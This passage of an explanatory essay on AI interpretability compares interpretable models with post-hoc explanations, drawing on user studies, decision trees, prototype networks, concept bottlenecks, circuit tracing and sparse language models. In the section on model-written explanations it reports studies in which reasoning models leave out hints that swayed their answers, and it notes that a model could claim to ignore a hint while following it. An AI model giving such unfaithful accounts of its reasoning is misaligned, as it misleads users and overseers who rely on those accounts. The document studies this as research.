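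In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, participants would have done better by accepting the model's price. People who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups at guessing the model's output and at estimating prices.

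The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price, which was clearly too much. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing any model, those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the final experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the weights did worse again, except for those who received a warning about the unusual combination of rooms. So a better interface can probably prevent the harm, but seeing the weights did not lead to better decisions in any of the experiments.

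The black boxes in these experiments came without post-hoc explanations, so the results are not evidence in favour of such explanations. The participants were also laypeople using an unfamiliar model for a short time, and a credit analyst who uses the same scorecard every day might do better.

### Reading small trees and short sums

Even very small models are easy to misread. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants had a decision tree with at most three questions on a path, a list of up to six weights, or a mixture of the two. These models explained the network, matching it on 90% of the cases shown, but they had the same form as models that researchers call interpretable.

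Participants using the tree matched the network on 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines. Someone who read the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. If participants' reading errors were independent of the tree's own errors, they read it correctly about 86% of the time for mushrooms and 81% for wines. With weights, the score for mushrooms was 65.6%, which implies about 70% correct readings under the same assumption. All participants had passed a comprehension test that another 300 people failed.

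Participants also tried to change the network's answer by changing one feature. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. The rate was lower with trees partly because the tree's cut-offs differed from the network's. Crossing the tree's cut-off would have worked if the tree had been the model.

### Conditions that a decision tree doesn't need

The path through a decision tree can include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on, even though the path looks like the reason for the decision. Suppose the small lender writes its two-out-of-three rule as a tree that tests income first, then debt, and then credit history if necessary.

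| Path through the tree | Decision | Conditions that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| stable income, low debt | approve | both |
| stable income, high debt, long history | approve | stable income, long history |
| stable income, high debt, short history | refuse | high debt, short history |
| unstable income, low debt, long history | approve | low debt, long history |
| unstable income, low debt, short history | refuse | unstable income, short history |
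| unstable income, high debt | refuse | both |

Four of the six paths contain an unnecessary condition, which in each case counted against the decision. One path amounts to the explanation that the lender refused an applicant because their income is stable, their debt is high and their credit history is short. Testing the features in a different order doesn't help, since every tree for this rule has the same problem.

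Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unnecessary conditions in decision trees from textbooks, research papers, and even software that searches for the best small tree. One path in such a tree tested five features, although two of them guaranteed the prediction. They also proved that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have paths with arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. They conclude that if "interpretable" means having short explanations, decision trees don't qualify. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue more generally that interpretable models need explaining too.

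The unnecessary conditions are true of the applicant and the tree tested them, so the path describes the computation faithfully, but it explains poorly why the lender refused. Software can remove these conditions almost instantly. The shortened reason is a post-hoc explanation, and the applicant is better off with it than with the path alone.

### Additive models that tell different stories

People can learn to read the curves of an additive model. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, correctly answered 83.2% of warm-up questions about a variant whose curves depend on other features.

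Reading a curve correctly is different from learning something about borrowers. Suppose everyone in a lender's records has exactly $2,000 in savings for each year in their job. Three formulas then give every one of them the same score:

| Score (savings in thousands of dollars) | Savings seem to | Score for 2 years in the job and $10,000 saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × years | make no difference | 8 |
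| 2 × savings | be all that matters | 20 |
| 6 × years − savings | count against the applicant | 2 |

Each formula faithfully describes its own calculation, but it's impossible to tell from the records which one is right about savings. The formulas give very different scores to a new applicant who doesn't fit the pattern, like the one in the last column.

Real features are rarely so closely related, but milder versions of the problem are common. The eight-feature apartment model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought participants might have taken this for a mistake. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

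*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that many additive models with similar accuracy look different to users, and proposes choosing among them to suit each user. This may make the models' curves easier to read. But a user who prefers curves that match their expectations could become more confident in those expectations without new evidence.

### Checking a misreading

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that readers made these mistakes and can correct them. A scorecard's points are the actual calculation, so anyone who doubts an interpretation can work through a case by hand. Careful reading of a LIME feature list isn't enough, because the list itself may be wrong about the model.

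The apartment experiments support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom was too high for a small apartment, and used this to construct the case on which the model would fail. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. One expert who notices such a weight can fix the model or warn thousands of users, even if most of them would never have noticed it.

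The reply is convincing for scorecards, small trees and additive models with meaningful features, provided that someone does check the calculation. Working through it can show how the lender used information about savings, though not what savings indicate about borrowers. The reply is weaker for image models that researchers call interpretable, because these usually contain a neural network, and people can check only the steps after it.

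### Prototype networks

The network that Rudin recommends for identifying birds, ProtoPNet, is an example. It first uses an ordinary deep network to turn a photograph into a grid of regions, each described by a list of numbers. It compares these with its prototypes, which are the lists of numbers for regions of training photographs. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species. The similarity between a region $z$ and a prototype $p$ is

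$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\lVert z-p\rVert$ is the distance between the two lists and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The closer the lists are, the higher the score. The network keeps the highest score for each prototype and predicts the species with the largest weighted sum. Users see the matching regions side by side, as if to say "this looks like that".

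Two image regions can have similar numbers without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a bird. The network still identified the bird correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head.

Because that noise was deliberately designed, it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in ordinary photographs. In a more realistic second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the training data came from two sources. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the photograph looked almost the same as its compressed version.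 The network had partly learned to recognize compression, but its explanations still showed only matching parts of birds. A doctor who used a network like this on scans could miss a similar shortcut, such as the word "portable" on X-rays.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each to test how well people use such explanations. They compared three interpretable models with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that produces a heatmap. Of the three, BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The table gives the results for bird photographs. In the last column, participants tried to pick the correct one of four predictions, so guessing would score 25%.

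| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The interpretable models misled them somewhat less often than the heatmaps did, but helped them less in choosing the correct prediction. Even so, participants across the studies said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones.

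For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two regions looked were almost uncorrelated with the network's scores (r = 0.06). Kim and colleagues also report a gap between people's ratings and the network's scores for ProtoPNet, but judging by the p-values, they had only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by species, so participants couldn't follow the process the network uses. This is a fair criticism of the test, but Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in trials. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

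### Concepts that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model also begins with a neural network, but that network outputs named concepts, such as "striped chest". A simple second step, often a weighted sum, turns the concepts into a prediction. If the network misses a striped chest, a user can correct that concept and see how the prediction changes.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with 705 people. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person saw ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

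| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts didn't make them significantly more accurate than showing them the prediction alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without those people, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, just significantly better than with the prediction alone (p = 0.049). The people who did change concepts may simply have been more motivated, though leaving out those who didn't made no such difference for emails. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could change a model's concepts reported giving its predictions little weight.

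Participants changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But correcting a concept makes sense only if its score means what its name suggests, and often it doesn't. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then used only these scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the concepts were useless for this task and the accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

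Researchers call this leakage. It happens because the score is a matter of degree. One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another, and these small differences carry information about which digit each one is.

Another of their experiments used the small lender's two-out-of-three rule, but gave the model only two of the three concepts. They measured success as the chance that the model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. Knowing only the true values of two concepts gives 0.875, but the model reached 0.999 because its scores for those two also carried information about the third. In the lender's case, a model might list only income and debt while its "income" score also reflected credit history. An applicant who checked the final sum would find it correct and still wrongly believe that the lender had used only income and debt.

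Replacing the scores with yes/no answers removes much of this information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that some can still leak if there are enough concepts. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage, and proposes separate measures of leakage.

### True rules from a secret model

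Companies that want to protect a trade secret may refuse to publish even a simple model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes that such a company keep its model secret and give each rejected applicant one true rule as an explanation. The method is for models that reject anyone who meets at least one rule in a set. The explanation must contain every condition of a rule that the applicant meets, but it may also contain other conditions that are true of the applicant.

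Suppose the lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000. This is true, but it leaves out that older people with the same income are refused too. The software selects the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few other refused people as possible. This makes it harder for a competitor to copy the model by sending in test applications.

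Zhong and colleagues compared their explanations with LIME's on three credit datasets, treating each explanation as a rule for refusing people. LIME's rules refused 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% of the people the model would have approved, while theirs refused none. Their explanations are guaranteed to score zero because each contains a complete rule from the model. An abductive explanation proved by a solver would also score zero, even for a neural network. So the comparison is a good argument for guarantees, but not for interpretable models in particular.

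The extra conditions are the kind that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva want to remove. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that turning 21 would help. If no rule in the model uses age, mentioning age would also seem to break the US requirement that a lender's reasons describe the factors it actually scored.

Zhong and colleagues defend the practice by noting that the lender could split its income rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then be an actual rule in the model. But here they treat two models as interchangeable whenever their outputs agree. By that standard, a proven statement about a neural network is faithful too, which weakens Rudin's case for replacing the network.

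The main advantage of an interpretable model is that people can check their understanding of it against the calculation. Secrecy also prevents the applicant from doing this, though a regulator with access to the rules still could.

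## How the argument applies to large neural networks

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. No scorecard can replace it, and it is far too big for the solvers that prove abductive explanations.

One part of Rudin's argument is stronger for a large language model. The narrower version of the claim covers only models with no exact description that people can understand, which excludes the small lender's network. A language model almost certainly has no such description, because it has memorized so many facts that follow no rule. For example, specifying a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so an exact description of a model that knows a million birthdays would need about a million characters for the birthdays alone, the length of two novels. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, reading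 a compressed model with 7 billion weights would take seven years without sleep. Any second model that people can read must therefore give different answers from the original on some inputs, and probably on a great many.

The argument assumes that an explanation covers every input, which is less often the case for large neural networks. Researchers mostly explain a single output or a narrow skill, such as closing a bracket, and these partial explanations can be true.

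Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model instead is the hardest part of the argument to apply to large neural networks. It depends on the interpretable model performing about as well as the black box, and nobody has a rule list that can write a letter or a computer program. People who want an interpretable language model therefore have to build an interpretable neural network. So far these networks either need a lot of computation for what they can do or are only partly interpretable.

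### Replacing part of the network

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trace the steps by which a language model arrives at a token. Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The method gets around this in five steps:

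1. Train a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons using "features". These are internal units, unlike the input features of earlier sections, and people can often name what they respond to, such as "number ending in 6". Only a small fraction of the millions of units are active at once.
2. Put the second network in the place of the neurons. The result is called a replacement model.
3. For one chosen prompt, add the difference between each original output and its imitation as a fixed error term, and copy the attention patterns from the original.
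4. Draw a graph of which units influenced which others, and remove the least important ones. This typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Change some of the units' activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Without error terms, the replacement model of step 2 is the kind of explanation model Rudin had in mind. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had ten million units, and its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text should be higher. Still, Rudin worried even about explanation models that are right 90% of the time.

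With the error terms, the replacement matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. This is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms are set to whatever values make the two match. Suppose someone adds an error term to the broker's rule, "approve if income is stable". For an applicant with a stable income, high debt and a short credit history, the rule gives 1 (approve) and the network gives 0 (refuse). An error term of −1 corrects the rule's output for this applicant, but it doesn't show that the network refused because of the high debt and short history.

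The amount hidden in this way varies from prompt to prompt. In one of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model much weaker than today's, refused a request for malicious software disguised with scrambled letters. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The second network had probably seen little text like this in training. Safety researchers most want to understand strange prompts of this kind.

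Copying the attention patterns hides other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step happened in the attention.

The best evidence for the method comes from step 5, since those experiments use the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the units for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91. By the same logic, the answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

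Across many pairs of units, the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Ameisen and colleagues call their checks coarse. They usually changed groups of units together, looked only at the direction of the effect, and picked the layers where the effect was largest. When they made the same change in the original model and the replacement model with error terms, the results were fairly similar one layer later but very different after many layers. The experiments support particular steps in a graph much better than they support the graph as a whole.

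### Right outputs, wrong steps

A replacement can also get every output right but be wrong about the computation, like the pair-checking description of a network that adds. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this for the type of second network that Anthropic uses. According to a longer write-up on the forum LessWrong, the researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so they knew how it worked. It takes two pairs of yes/no inputs and outputs "yes" if exactly one input in each pair is "yes". Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the two results.

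The replacement reproduced the output for all 16 possible inputs, but it did so in one step, using a learned lookup table with an entry for each of the four combinations that give "yes". Its second layer did nothing. A graph drawn from it would leave out the intermediate step. The researchers attribute this to the usual way of training these replacements, which penalizes active units. A unit in the first layer can contribute to every later layer with almost no extra penalty, so skipping the middle of a calculation incurs a smaller penalty than representing it.

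The evidence that this happens in real language models is indirect. In Google's Gemma 2, this type of replacement attributed nearly all of the influence on the output to the first two layers, while a type that imitates each layer separately spread it evenly across the layers.

Researchers would not need a replacement if they could trace the computation through the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) finds that this is more practical than most researchers had assumed, because describing a computation takes about as few neurons as artificial units. People would still have to work out what each neuron responds to.

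### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers often make a network easier to study by simplifying its internal numbers and keeping only the strongest patterns. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small networks on strings of brackets in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. After "([", for instance, the next closing bracket must be "]". The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

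One stand-in kept only four dimensions of the numbers that an attention layer uses to find the matching bracket. It made nearly all the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets from the training data, but often disagreed with it on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. Anyone who studied this stand-in would have underestimated the network. A different stand-in, in which the layer attends to a single bracket, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more than ten deep, so it would have made the network seem more capable than it was.

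Larger networks trained on Java code gave similar results when Friedman and colleagues tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Results were worst for predicting a word that had already appeared in the same piece of code. When they simplified one attention component, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. There was no such drop for more deeply nested Java code, so new data don't always reveal a poor simplification.

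A likely cause is that the strongest patterns in a network are not always the ones it needs. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network had learned to detect both an easy property of its inputs and a hard one. The two strongest dimensions were enough to detect the easy property perfectly, but with fewer than four, detection of the hard property was no better than chance.

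The fidelity of an explanation depends on the model's inputs, as it did earlier with loan applicants, but this problem is worse for language models. A lender can sample its applicants and expect next month's to be similar. People often give a language model text that nobody has written before, and testing an explanation on familiar text may reveal little about how faithful it is on new text.

### Proofs that rest on a partial explanation

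An incomplete explanation can still support a proof if the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

Their explanation is that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. If the largest number is five more than each of the other three, it gets over 99% of the attention. If it is only one more, it gets about 53%.

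The networks also contain many small values with no visible pattern, which the explanation ignores as noise. In a proof, the researchers set this noise to the values that most favor a wrong answer. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also do so with the real values. But the worst cases for separate sources of noise add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and three sources of noise could each take away up to 2. The worst-case loss is 6 points, so the proof fails, even if the three sources nearly cancel out in practice.

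| How the proof uses the explanation | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all: run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Partly: study attention and copying separately, but check each one exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More fully: rely on the patterns in both | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The model's real accuracy is 99.92%, almost 30 percentage points above what the shortest proof in the table guarantees. All three guarantees are still true, and none requires a complete explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful one allows a higher guarantee or a shorter proof.

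The approach is still far from practical for large models. Gross and colleagues see the build-up of noise as the main obstacle, and a large network has many more places for noise to build up than their single-layer model. Their method also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful letter. And a refused applicant couldn't learn anything about their own case from a guarantee about average accuracy.

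### Explanations that the model writes

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Rudin's argument doesn't apply directly to either kind of text, because no second model is imitating the first. Text written before the answer can even be part of the computation, since the network takes its own earlier words as input. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the text describes what produced the answer.

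Researchers test written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a question, for example that the user prefers a certain answer. They then select the cases in which the hint influenced the answer, and check whether the text mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 such cases from reasoning models whose weights are public:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
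|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the final answer would find out about the hint a third of the time, compared with 88% for a user who could also read the thinking, so companies that hide the thinking are withholding the better explanation.

These rates depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful. A second method, which combined keyword patterns with another language model, gave 82.6%. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Mentioning a hint is also an easy test to pass, since a model could mention the hint, write that it is ignoring it, and follow it anyway.

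Counterfactuals that a model writes about its own answers are easier to check because researchers can run the model again with the change made. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models predicted people's incomes and then described a change that was supposed to reverse the prediction. When the change could be any size, an average of 97.1% of the changes worked. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the average fell to 36.3%, and OpenAI's o3 reached only about 40%. More capable models were not clearly better at the task. Across all the models and datasets, only 14.9% of the answers were the smallest change that worked.

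The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because a big enough change will reverse almost any prediction. The small lender could truthfully tell its applicant with high debt and a short history that low debt and a long history would have led to approval, even though the applicant needed only one of the two.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same test to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It also compares the words a model changes with the words people marked as the reasons for the right answer. That comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the model may have relied on other words.

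A false counterfactual does little harm if someone tests it on the model before passing it on, because any counterfactual that passes is true of the model. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of holding, at least one of five would hold about 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that wrongly predicts its own behaviour may well repeat the mistake.

### Networks built to be readable

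In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made language models easier to understand by removing connections. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other unit stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention component copies that record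 to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues' most convincing result is a prediction about new inputs. They found that a circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, and reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Keeping these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an unsolved problem. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models.

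The extracted circuits can also mislead. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in most comparisons. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". It seems the search can assemble a circuit for a task the model never performs.

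Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her". In the sentences used to find the circuit, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by either of two rules, matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second. If both names are women's, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model chose correctly for 81% of sentences with two men or two women. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the accuracy threshold almost never chose correctly, so they must have followed the second rule.

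Drori switched units off differently from Gao and colleagues, and thinks that Gao and colleagues' method may give more faithful circuits. Drori's results count against the search for circuits, but do not settle whether sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the idea that they are. It finds that people can explain a substantial share of a sparse model's remaining weights one at a time, which they cannot do for ordinary models.

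Concept bottlenecks, which calculate the output from named concepts, are a less resource-intensive way to make part of a language model readable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often lower accuracy, because the model loses information that the concepts don't cover. Some newer designs keep that information in an extra, unnamed channel. *Concept Layers* (2025) proposes inserting concepts into an existing language model instead of building a new one.

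Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Their software labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts, and the model learned these along with the text. Its score for each possible next token $y$ is an exact sum,

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

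where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the score for the word "refuse" is 2.5, made up of 2 from "debt", −0.5 from "income" and a remainder of 1. If someone removes the contribution of "debt", the score falls by exactly 2.

Madsen and colleagues use this kind of prediction to test faithfulness. An explanation must predict how the score will change when someone alters the part of the input it names, and the alteration must be of a kind used in training. They accept that post-hoc methods can pass this test, but object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. This claim is more cautious than Rudin's and easier to defend. They also object that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary, since two equally accurate models may have contradictory explanations for the same input.

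They also deny that the whole model is understandable. The concepts come just before the output, and the billions of weights that determine how active the concept "debt" is are as opaque as in any other model. A concept can also leak information that its name doesn't suggest, as in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap may be due as much to that difference as to the concepts. In separate experiments, Madsen and colleagues increased computing power a thousandfold and found that adding concepts carried a small penalty, which did not grow. If this continues at larger scales, a concept layer would be practical even for the leading models. Weight-sparse training reveals far more of the computation, but it is too inefficient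 to use for those models.

### Using models that nobody can fully explain

Rudin's view allows black boxes where nobody needs an explanation, and one position is to use large language models only in such cases. If a separate program checks every step of a mathematical proof written by a model, it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. A person can likewise check the wording of a letter. But the stakes are not always clear in advance, since someone who uses a model to write letters may later ask it which medicines are safe to combine.

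Another position is to accept partial explanations for well-defined tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. Components called bridges translate between the two models' internal states. In an early trial, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and used the bridges to carry the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

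Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish "pragmatic" research, which aims at particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" research, which aims to understand a model completely. They propose judging any explanation on five points, including whether the parts it names are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether people who have read it predict the model's behaviour better than people who haven't. They acknowledge that no theory determines what score is good enough. Results from Friedman and colleagues and from Drori suggest that these tests should include inputs unlike the ones that produced the explanation, since an explanation of how a model refuses ordinary requests, for example, may not apply to a request in scrambled letters.

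The third position is to build readable models, as Madsen and colleagues recommend. Researchers who have built such models disagree about whether to do so. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the OpenAI team, calls the need for special training a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. Gao and colleagues also allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a fully readable model that is equally capable might not exist.

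A lender can avoid choosing between these positions by limiting what the language model does. The model could read an applicant's payslips and bank statements and record whether income is stable, debt is low and the credit history is long. The lender would then use the published scorecard to make the decision. It might be impossible to say why the model recorded an income as unstable, but the applicant could see the entry, prove it wrong with the same payslips, and work out from the scorecard whether the correction changes the result.
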